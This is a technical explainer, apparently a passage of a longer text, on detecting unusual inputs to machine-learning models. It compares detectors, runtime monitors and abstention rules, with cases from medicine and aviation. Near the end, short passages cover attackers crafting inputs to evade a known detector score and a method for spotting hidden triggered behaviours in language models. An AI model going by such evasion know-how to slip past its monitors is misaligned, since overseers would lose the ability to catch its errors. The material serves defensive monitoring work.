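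Their method first divides each embedding by its length, so that every vector has length 1. Suppose a reference embedding has length 10. An ordinary new input has an embedding that points in the same direction but has length 20, so its distance from the reference is 10. An unfamiliar input has an embedding of length 5 that points 60 degrees away from the reference. Its distance is only 8.7, so it looks less unusual than the ordinary input. After normalising, the distances are 0 for the ordinary input and 1 for the unfamiliar one.

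On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, normalising the embeddings reduced the share of unfamiliar images the method missed from about 99% to about 38%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The table gives results for ordinarily trained networks, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images. Detection rates are for a 5% false-alarm rate. The energy score combines all the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

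| Score | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: detection rate | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.909 | 42% | 0.820 | 33% |
| Energy | 0.931 | 62% | 0.862 | 42% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.865 | 62% | 0.555 | 13% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.946 | 71% | 0.844 | 45% |

On ImageNet, the neighbour distance had the highest detection rate but a lower AUROC than the energy score. Its AUROC was 0.974 on close-ups of textures but only 0.741 on photographs of places, where even the highest class probability did better (0.798).

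Changing the embedding helped more than changing the score. Sun and colleagues also trained networks with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same class together. On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC of the neighbour distance from 0.844 to 0.909.

The search added little time. With all the training images as reference data, the network and search together took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for the network alone. Using a random 1% of the reference data gave almost the same accuracy with no measurable delay, as long as k was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

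### LOF and other detectors on the same embeddings

Some earlier work applied ordinary outlier detectors to the inputs of neural networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) reported that an unsupervised detector could detect unfamiliar inputs, but that a supervised detector trained with arbitrary images as examples of such inputs was more reliable.

Sun and colleagues compared several detectors on one set of CIFAR-10 embeddings from a contrastively trained network.

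| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.979 | 89% |
| LOF | 0.935 | 60% |
| PCA | 0.831 | 63% |
| Isolation forest | 0.770 | 35% |
| One-class SVM | 0.652 | 48% |
| LODA | 0.626 | 24% |

LOF came second by AUROC but well behind the plain neighbour distance. One possible reason is that contrastive training makes the classes compact, which may leave little difference in density for LOF to correct. The comparison did not include HBOS or ECOD. LODA, the method in the table most similar to HBOS, came last. It builds histograms along random directions instead of along the original features.

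### Why rotation matters to per-feature scores

The columns of an embedding often have no individual meaning, unlike columns such as temperature or age in a table of patients. If h is the embedding, the final layer of a classifier computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. If we rotate every embedding with a rotation matrix R and replace W with WRᵀ, the output is WRᵀRh + b, which equals Wh + b because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The final layer therefore provides no reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

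Rotating the data leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so the scores from LOF and the nearest-neighbour distance stay the same. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change either, because the covariance matrix rotates with the data. But rotation changes every histogram and ECDF, so the scores from HBOS and ECOD change too.

The ten points show how large the effect can be. Rotating them by 45 degrees replaces the two features with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The second feature is then 0 for the nine diagonal points, while the value for q is 2.12.

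| Detector | Rank of q before the turn | Rank of q after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| LOF (k = 2) | 1st | 1st |
| HBOS (three bins) | 10th | 1st |
| ECOD, published formula | 10th | 1st |

With the axes rotated, q scores 2.20 under HBOS and 2.81 under ECOD, while the highest scores on the diagonal are 0.29 and 2.41, respectively. This rotation helps, but reversing it undoes the gain. An operator who applies HBOS or ECOD to an embedding gets whichever axes training happened to produce.

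Some embeddings have meaningful axes. Many image networks apply max(0, t) to each number separately, which ties the information to particular axes, so a per-feature score may work on their embeddings. For other embeddings, rotating the data onto its principal components first would at least give the axes a definition, but the explanations would no longer be readable. Wide embeddings are still a problem for ECOD either way, because one extreme value barely changes a sum over thousands of features.

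### What the network's own confidence measures

Confidence scores, such as the highest class probability, need no reference data or search. But Li, Lu and colleagues point out that these scores measure how sure the network is about which label to choose, not whether the input is familiar.

An ordinary photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, so a network can reasonably divide its confidence among the three labels even though the image is familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared such multi-label ImageNet photographs with images of unfamiliar objects, confidence scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident on striped textures, which belong to none of the ImageNet classes, as on familiar images, and detection was no better than chance. Across 14 networks and several image collections, confidence-based scores missed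 more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

They found the same in text. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96% of familiar examples, but flagging inputs by its confidence missed more than 92% of those from each of two other data sets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of its questions correctly, and failing to flag those would do little harm.

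Confidence is a better guide than a distance score to mistakes on familiar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple probability scores best identified misclassified images from the usual source. A monitor can therefore use confidence to find doubtful answers and a distance score to find unfamiliar inputs, with a separate threshold for each.

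### Near and far inputs

Unusual inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the standard benchmark for this task, separates near inputs, which differ from the training data only in what they show, from far inputs, which also differ obviously in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the near inputs are small photographs from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For a network trained on X-rays of adult chests, X-rays of children's chests would be near and X-rays of knees would be far.

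*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the benchmark to 40 methods and to ImageNet, and researchers still use it. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 others on four of the benchmark's image collections. It has separate tables for near and far inputs, and for three network designs on the full ImageNet.

No score is best under all these conditions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested many detectors on networks trained on four image collections. They grouped the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far by their distance in the embedding of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. For convolutional networks such as ResNet, scores based on the margin between the classes did best on near inputs, while scores based on the geometry of the embedding became more competitive as the inputs grew more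 distant. For vision transformers, a newer design, the leading scores mostly measured how badly the main directions of the training data reconstruct an embedding. They also cite a study of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training, in which no detector was best for all 56.

Their explanation is that the best score depends on how tightly the embeddings of each class cluster and how evenly the classes spread out. They measured this in eight ways on the training data and used the results to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network, without using any unusual inputs. The best detector on the shortlist cut the performance gap between the strongest single default and the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist, because an operator without labelled outliers would not know which shortlisted detector was best.

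Recent work has also improved the Mahalanobis distance, which had failed on ImageNet in Sun and colleagues' tests. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each embedding by its length before computing the distance, as the neighbour method does, and reports beating the neighbour distance in every case it considered. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the score was sound in principle but unsuited to raw embeddings. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised version and reports further gains.

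### Errors in the benchmarks

A detector can also score poorly because the test is wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar inputs, but the model had trained on memos, and those same memos were in the detector's reference data. Because the detector had been fitted to them, it reasonably rated them as more ordinary than new documents of the familiar kinds.

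Balachandran then removed the memos, retrained the model and refitted the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC with memos in the reference data | AUROC without them |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under audit | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.634 | 0.924 |

Balachandran proposes a warning sign for this error. If a classifier trained on labelled examples separates the two groups perfectly while every unsupervised detector does badly, the "unfamiliar" class may be in the reference data. In a controlled test, the sign appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated set-ups and in one of 32 clean ones. Work from 2023, cited in the paper, found that in some popular test sets of images meant to be unfamiliar to ImageNet networks, more than half contained objects from the familiar classes.

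### When unfamiliar images look more likely

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can compute the likelihood of any new input under it. Flagging low-likelihood inputs seems a natural way to find unfamiliar ones, and many researchers expected it to be safer than relying on a classifier.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that using likelihood to detect unusual inputs could fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. They report results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value. A lower figure means a more likely image.

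| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

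For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could partly explain the difference by how much the pixel values vary in each collection. Suppose ordinary inputs have 3,072 independent features, each standard normal, so their squared distance from the centre averages 3,072. Unfamiliar inputs with the same centre but half the standard deviation have an average squared distance of 768. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, so a model trained on the ordinary inputs assigns all the unfamiliar ones a higher density. A model trained on the narrower group instead would assign the wider group a lower density, so the failure occurs in only one direction, as it did in the real result.

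The k-th neighbour distance would also fail in this example, because the squared distance between an unfamiliar input and an ordinary one averages 3,840, while the squared distance between two ordinary inputs averages 6,144. An operator can guard against this by also flagging inputs that look too ordinary, meaning that they score lower than nearly all held-out inputs.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

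Li, Lu and colleagues argue that such failures have a common cause. An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different source. Distance scores instead measure whether the embedding is far from those of the training data, confidence scores measure whether the label is uncertain, and generative models measure whether the input is likely under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the answer to the operator's question depends on the ratio

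p(x | unfamiliar source) / p(x | familiar source),

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

They illustrate this with one feature. Familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct model of the familiar data has an AUROC of 0.855, because it also gives very low values high outlier scores. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher values higher outlier scores and has an AUROC of 0.921. So a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. But if the unfamiliar values lay around −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct one's would still be 0.855. The correct model is therefore the better choice for an operator who does not know where the unfamiliar values will lie.

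In experiments on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples to test how much information the embeddings contain for telling the two apart. Even this classifier could not fully separate them. With the largest network they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, the error on the hardest collection was still more than 5%. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the embedding, which is too strong a claim because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

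The second kind of error comes from irrelevant directions in the embedding. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for each collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best components for one collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Two common-sense remedies also have limits. One is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like the familiar classes. The other remedy is to train the network to be uncertain on a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection on most collections but cut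 the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. That is a drawback because a good classifier should recognise a cat in a blurred photograph, not reject the image.

Balachandran describes his results as complementary to this argument. In 19 tests without the memo error, a classifier trained with labels found the unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no unsupervised detector matched it. The measurements contained the information needed to find these inputs, but there was no way to determine which part of it was relevant without labels.

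The criticism applies most strongly to the claim that a detector can detect when inputs come from a different source. It matters less for an operator who wants to find inputs far from anything the model has handled before, because distance scores measure that, within the limits of the embedding. The dogs that looked like cats are a problem in both cases.

### Text embeddings

The usual method for text is to turn each text into an embedding with a language model, then score the embedding with an ordinary detector. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP-ADBench* on eight collections of text. In each collection, they treated one category as anomalous and reduced it to 3–6% of the texts. The detectors learned from 70% of the normal texts, so their reference data contained no anomalies.

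The table shows the AUROC of three detectors on OpenAI's embeddings. LUNAR is a neural network that learns to score a text from the distances to its nearest neighbours. DATE, in the last column, is a network that takes the text itself as input and learns by detecting replaced words.

| Collection | LOF | ECOD | LUNAR | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.891 | 0.764 | 0.923 | 0.812 |
| BBC News | 0.956 | 0.722 | 0.973 | 0.903 |
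| Email spam | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
| Emotion | 0.730 | 0.621 | 0.933 | 0.629 |
| Movie reviews | 0.616 | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.519 |
| N24News | 0.781 | 0.734 | 0.832 | 0.749 |
| SMS spam | 0.786 | 0.432 | 0.719 | 0.940 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.873 | 0.598 | 0.945 | 0.609 |
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.692 | 0.863 | 0.766 |

LOF beat ECOD on six of the eight collections, as expected from the argument about rotation. Several figures in the published table are identical for different detectors, which suggests copying errors, so the tie on email spam may not be real and only the overall pattern is reliable.

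The embedding mattered as much as the detector. With the older BERT embeddings, LOF's mean AUROC was only 0.689. DATE scored highest on both spam collections, where the anomalies contain telltale phone numbers, codes and capital letters. A text embedding that mainly captures meaning may discard such details.

Two later benchmarks are broader. *TAD-Bench* (2025) includes HBOS as well as ECOD and the nearest-neighbour distance. *Text-ADBench* (2025) finds that results on earlier collections largely predict results on a new one, so an operator could test a few detectors on a labelled collection and estimate how the others would do.

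### Activations inside language models

Anyone who runs a language model can also score its activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it processes a prompt. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) fits a one-class SVM to the activations of large language models on conversations about an expected subject, and compares the layers to find which best represent the subject. Someone who uses a model through a commercial API usually can't access its activations and has to embed the prompts with a separate model.

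*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores a prompt by comparing the monitored model's activations with those of a reference model trained to reproduce them on harmless text. The activations agree closely on similar text. They differ when a prompt triggers something in the monitored model that the harmless text never did, because the reference model has not learned to imitate it. The score is either the size of the difference or the angle between the two sets of activations, and the angle separated the prompts more sharply.

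This score depends heavily on what the harmless text covers. If that text contains no Welsh, the reference model was not trained to imitate the other model on Welsh, so a harmless Welsh prompt may also get a high score.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies similar scores to a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is false. This task differs from flagging unusual prompts, because a model can answer a strange question correctly or a common one wrongly.

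### What counts as the training distribution

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) notes that researchers usually test out-of-distribution detection by training a model on one data set and testing it on another, so the two sources are clearly separate. A language model trained on much of the web has no such boundary. Its training text includes many languages, computer code, jokes and spelling mistakes, and few people outside the company that trained it can inspect that text.

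The phrase can therefore refer to several different collections:

- The web text from the first stage of training. Very little is unusual by this standard, and rare subjects are often still present thousands of times.
- The example conversations from later training, which taught the model how to respond. A prompt can be ordinary web text and still be unlike any of these.
- The prompts on which somebody tested the model. An input far from all of them is one for which nobody has checked the model's behaviour.
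- The operator's own past traffic.

In a bank's customer-service chat, a request for Python code would be ordinary by the first two standards but unusual by the fourth and probably by the third. *OpenOOD* leaves the definition of the training distribution to the application. For most operators, that means tested prompts or past traffic, because those are the collections they have.

### Rare but harmless prompts

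Benchmarks such as *NLP-ADBench* measure how well a detector finds texts from a rare category, whether or not those texts are harmful. In the BBC collection, the anomalies are articles about entertainment. In AG News, they are supposed to be world news, but the two printed examples are stock-market reports. A detector that flags all of these gets a high AUROC, but every one would be a false alarm for an operator looking for attacks or faults.

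In live traffic, the same thing can happen to code and to prompts in dialect or less common languages. A low overall false-alarm rate can hide this, as with the adults' and children's X-rays.

The number of neighbours, k, can determine whether LOF scores a small group as unusual. If 20 of 10,000 reference prompts are in Welsh and k = 50, at least 30 of a new Welsh prompt's nearest neighbours must be in other languages, so the prompt is likely to get a high score even if it is ordinary for a Welsh speaker. With k = 10, all its neighbours can be Welsh, so its score can be low. However, the smaller k also makes a new harmful prompt more likely to get a low score if the reference data contains a group of 20 like it.

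Before deploying a detector, an operator can collect a few hundred harmless prompts for each group that matters, such as a language, a dialect or a type of code, and count how many the detector flags in each group. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it should flag about three out of 300. If it flags 30 out of 300 Welsh prompts, the operator can first try adding more Welsh to the reference data, provided somebody has checked that the model answers Welsh prompts properly.

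## Deciding what happens to a flagged input

A flag means only that an input is unusual. The model's output for it may still be right, and its output for an ordinary-looking input may be wrong. For a chest X-ray classifier trained on adults, the four cases might look like this:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | An adult's X-ray with obvious pneumonia | An adult's X-ray with a small tumour that the model misses |
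| Unusual input | An X-ray from a new scanner that the model reads correctly | A knee X-ray that the model classes as lung disease |

An outlier detector separates unusual inputs from typical ones, but an operator mostly cares whether the model's output is correct. Even a perfect detector would flag an X-ray from a new scanner that the model reads correctly, and would let through a typical-looking X-ray in which the model misses a tumour.

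### Errors that a perfect detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged by how many of the model's errors it catches. They simulated a detector that always correctly identifies whether an image comes from an unfamiliar source, and tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new kinds of object, while others contained blurred or brightened photographs, or images altered to mislead the network.

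The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests with new kinds of object. It did worse on the altered photographs, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. For example, one level of brightening lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would throw away about four correct answers for every error.

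A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch a much smaller share of errors in live use than in these tests, because unfamiliar inputs are rarer in live use. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar images wrong and every unfamiliar image wrong. In a test with 10,000 of each, the network makes 10,600 errors and the detector catches 94% of them. If only 100 unfamiliar images arrive with the 10,000 familiar ones, the network makes 700 errors and the detector catches 14%.

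Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed when they counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. Leaving misclassified training images out of one monitor's reference data raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its flags that were right. One of the networks had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

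### A runway detector and its monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measures prevented errors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The study divides all images into shares:

- The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
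- The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- The availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a landing. Another is a per-feature outlier detector, which rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data. A third checks the network's layer just before the output and rejects values outside the ranges seen when the network was right. The last two columns of the table can be derived from the others.

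| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate, rejected images | Error rate, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image features | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave an error rate of about 20.2% in both groups, so the outlier detector did hardly better than chance on these images. The study treats the monitors as complementary because their safety gains nearly add up when they run together, but the same would be true of monitors that rejected images at random.

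The outlier detector rejected damaged images much more often, though not always usefully. With light random noise, it caught every error but rejected 99.8% of the images, which would leave the aircraft with almost no runway detection. With a medium level of one kind of blur, it rejected 19% of the images, but only 31% of those contained errors, compared with 39% of all the blurred images. According to the study, monitors like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

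### Trading coverage for accuracy

A model that may decline to answer is doing selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions. If s(x) is 1 when the system answers input x and 0 when it abstains, then

coverage = P[s(X) = 1]

risk = E[loss | s(X) = 1].

If every error counts as a loss of 1, the risk is the error rate among the answered inputs, and the accuracy is 1 minus the risk. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk. Plotting all the pairs gives the risk-coverage curve, or the accuracy-coverage curve if the vertical axis shows accuracy.

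Suppose ten inputs arrive, and the model is wrong on the two with the highest outlier scores and the one with the fourth-lowest score. The system answers the inputs with the lowest scores first.

| Coverage | Errors among answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 70% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 78% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 88% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 75% |
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 100% |

Declining the two strangest inputs raises accuracy from 70% to 88%. Declining three more lowers it to 80%, because the system would have answered those correctly, and it still gets an ordinary-looking input wrong.

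The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises the whole table. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the average of the risks at evenly spaced coverages. Here, the average over all ten possible coverages is 0.14. A random order would give 0.30 on average, and the best possible order, with all three errors last, would give 0.06. Published areas are not always comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its normalisation gives slightly larger values than some others.

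An operator with a fixed tolerance for errors can instead look for the highest coverage that stays within it. In this example, the highest coverage within a 15% error limit is 80%. Ten inputs are far too few to rely on, however. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) sets the threshold with an algorithm that takes both a target risk and a confidence level. Like any estimate of accuracy, this requires inputs with known correct answers.

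Chow's rule sets the threshold for answering from the costs of errors and abstentions. If a wrong answer costs €10 and an abstention costs €1, the system should answer only when the chance of an error is below 10%. An outlier score does not give that chance directly, so the operator has to measure how often the model errs at different scores. The model's own confidence may predict errors better.

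### What the system can do with a flag

Logging the flag and using the output anyway requires only storage and someone to read the log. This is unsafe when a single wrong output can cause serious harm, but it suits a trial period. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial of COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before two emergency departments in San Diego started using its alerts, physicians reviewed its outputs in a "silent mode" and the team adjusted the algorithm.

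A warning beside the output is useful only if the user has the time and knowledge to check that output. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which messages about outliers helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes. A warning offers little protection if the system acts before anyone reads it.

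When a system abstains, its users need to know what to do next. COMPOSER labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score, but Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat these patients differently from those with a low score. If a nurse assumes that no alert means low risk, abstaining can be as harmful as a wrong low score.

Asking for more information can resolve some of these cases. If many of a patient's measurements are missing, the system could suggest further laboratory tests. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) takes a similar approach to questions about images, looking for further evidence before abstaining when the model is unsure of an answer. Asking for more information requires a source that the model has not already used, and it is unsafe when a delay could cause harm.

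Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added such a step to COMPOSER in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. When the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes. The system then raises an alarm only if sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In live use on 754 emergency visits, 58% of the combined system's alarms were correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and both systems detected 71% of sepsis cases. The step runs when the risk score is uncertain, not when an input is flagged as an outlier, but an outlier monitor could use the same design.

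A simpler fallback for flagged inputs, such as a fixed rule or an older model, needs testing on the kinds of input that the main model cannot handle. It is also unsafe if it depends on the same faulty data as the main model. For example, if a frozen temperature sensor triggers the flag, a fallback that reads the same sensor will be wrong too.

Sending flagged inputs to people requires enough reviewers to handle sudden increases in flags. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo said its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests caused delays that added to the congestion (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). These requests may not have come from outlier detectors, but outlier flags can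 also surge, because one event can make many inputs unusual. If reviewers can handle 100 flags an hour and 400 an hour arrive, 600 flags will be waiting after two hours, which is six hours of work.

Stopping is a safe response only if the system can reach a state where doing nothing is safe. A bank can hold a payment, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a stationary car can be a hazard. During the same power cut, San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in November 2026 when they could not get through flooded streets. A driving system therefore needs a way to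 pull over somewhere safe and must start early enough to get there.

### How the choice of detector changes the losses

Suppose a per-feature detector catches 90% of inputs with an extreme value but only 5% of broken combinations, such as box q. A neighbour-based detector catches 70% of both. If e is the share of anomalies that are extreme values, the per-feature detector catches more when

0.90e + 0.05(1 − e) > 0.70,

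which means that e must be above about 76%. An operator who tests only with extreme values would choose the per-feature detector, and would then miss nearly every mismatch.

The two kinds of miss may not be equally harmful. If missing a broken combination is ten times as harmful as missing an extreme value, the per-feature detector is better only when extreme values make up more than 97% of anomalies.

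False alarms cost money too. The expected loss per input is

share unusual × miss rate × cost of a miss + share ordinary × false-alarm rate × cost of an alarm.

This leaves out the cost of reviewing true anomalies, which is small when they are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, 50 of each kind, and reviewing a false alarm costs €5. The per-feature detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the neighbour-based one has a rate of 3%. The table gives the total loss.

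| | If a miss costs €1,000 | If a miss costs €100 |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | €100,000 | €10,000 |
| Per-feature | €57,495 | €10,245 |
| Neighbour-based | €44,985 | €17,985 |

The neighbour-based detector is the better choice when a miss is expensive, even though it raises three times as many false alarms. If a miss costs only €100, using no detector at all is cheapest.

The cost of a miss should be an average over all missed anomalies, including those the model handles correctly. If an error costs €1,000 but the model is right on 60% of missed anomalies, the average miss costs €400.

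If a review costs €5 and a miss costs €1,000, a flag is worth reviewing when it has more than about a 0.5% chance of being right. A system can therefore be worth running even if nearly all its flags are false, as is common when outliers are rare.

### Running two detectors together

An operator can also run both detectors and flag an input if either one does. If the two detectors miss anomalies of each kind independently, together they catch 97% of extreme values and 71.5% of broken combinations. The combined false-alarm rate is at most 4%, the sum of the two detectors' rates. If each miss costs €1,000, the loss is at most €35,730, which is lower than for either detector alone.

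The detectors may well miss the same inputs. In the worst case, the pair catches no more of each kind than the better detector for that kind does alone, which is 90% of one and 70% of the other. The loss is then at most €39,980, which is still lower. If a miss costs €100, running both detectors costs more than running either alone, because the additional false alarms cost more than the additional catches save.

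Requiring both detectors to flag an input reduces false alarms but misses most of the broken combinations. If the detectors' misses were independent, both would flag only 3.5% of these combinations.

### Reviewers, fatigue and unequal delays

A reviewer needs to know why the system flagged an input. ECOD's per-feature contributions or the most similar ordinary records, for example, can help explain this. The screen should describe the input as unusual, not dangerous or fraudulent, because the detector measures only how unusual it is. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded an opinion can also help guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence.

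When reviewers get too many flags, they pay less attention to each one. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real problems flagged when they get 50 flags a day, but only 40% when they get 500. Lowering the threshold might raise the share of real problems the detector flags from 70% to 85%, while increasing the number of flags from 50 to 500 a day. The share of all real problems that reviewers recognise would then fall from 63% to 34%.

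The San Diego hospitals kept the number of sepsis alerts low. Boussina and colleagues report an average of 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse. After a nurse responded, the system sent no further alert for that patient for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the response. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding, and in more than half of cases they said they would notify a physician immediately.

The effect of unequal flagging depends on what happens to flagged inputs. In the earlier example of a hospital with false-alarm rates of 0.5% for adults and 10.5% for children, only logging the flags would delay nobody. If each flag sends the X-ray to a specialist with a four-hour queue, false alarms add an average of 25 minutes per child and about one minute per adult. If the model is less accurate for children, shortening the queue may be better than reducing the number of flags until the hospital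 has a model that works for both groups.

Some differences in rejection rates between groups are deliberate. COMPOSER compares new cases with separate reference sets for patients with and without sepsis, so its developers could control the two rejection rates separately, although this required labelled cases. It marked about 8% of the prediction periods of patients with sepsis as indeterminate, compared with about 20% for other patients. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant period rejected.

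### Opponents who know the score

An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can make harmful inputs look ordinary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists deliberate attacks among the causes of errors on ordinary-looking data, because the changes may be invisible to people. Inputs that raise no alarm may therefore still be unsafe.

Keeping the score and threshold secret makes evasion harder, but an operator should not depend on secrecy. Limits on what the model is allowed to do still work when the detector misses an attack. Reviewing random unflagged inputs can reveal some of what the detector misses, although a small sample gives weak reassurance. If reviewers check 300 and find nothing harmful, as many as about 1% of unflagged inputs could still be harmful.

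### Did the sepsis alerts help patients?

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the San Diego launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for season, age and other factors predicted a death rate of 11.4% without the alerts, so the estimated benefit is 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. More than half of this estimate depends on the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

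The study also doesn't show how much the outlier check contributed, because no group of patients had COMPOSER without it. In an earlier test on intensive-care records from another hospital, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, but the two networks differed in more than the outlier check.

The hospitals also monitored the whole stream of inputs. A dashboard compared each feature's median with limits from the training data, and the team checked the model's accuracy every two weeks. The 2021 paper on COMPOSER suggests using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases as a further signal that the model may need retraining.

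### Guidance for aviation

The European aviation regulator EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). An earlier joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, includes out-of-distribution inputs in its safety assessment and covers runtime monitoring for a system that spots other aircraft.

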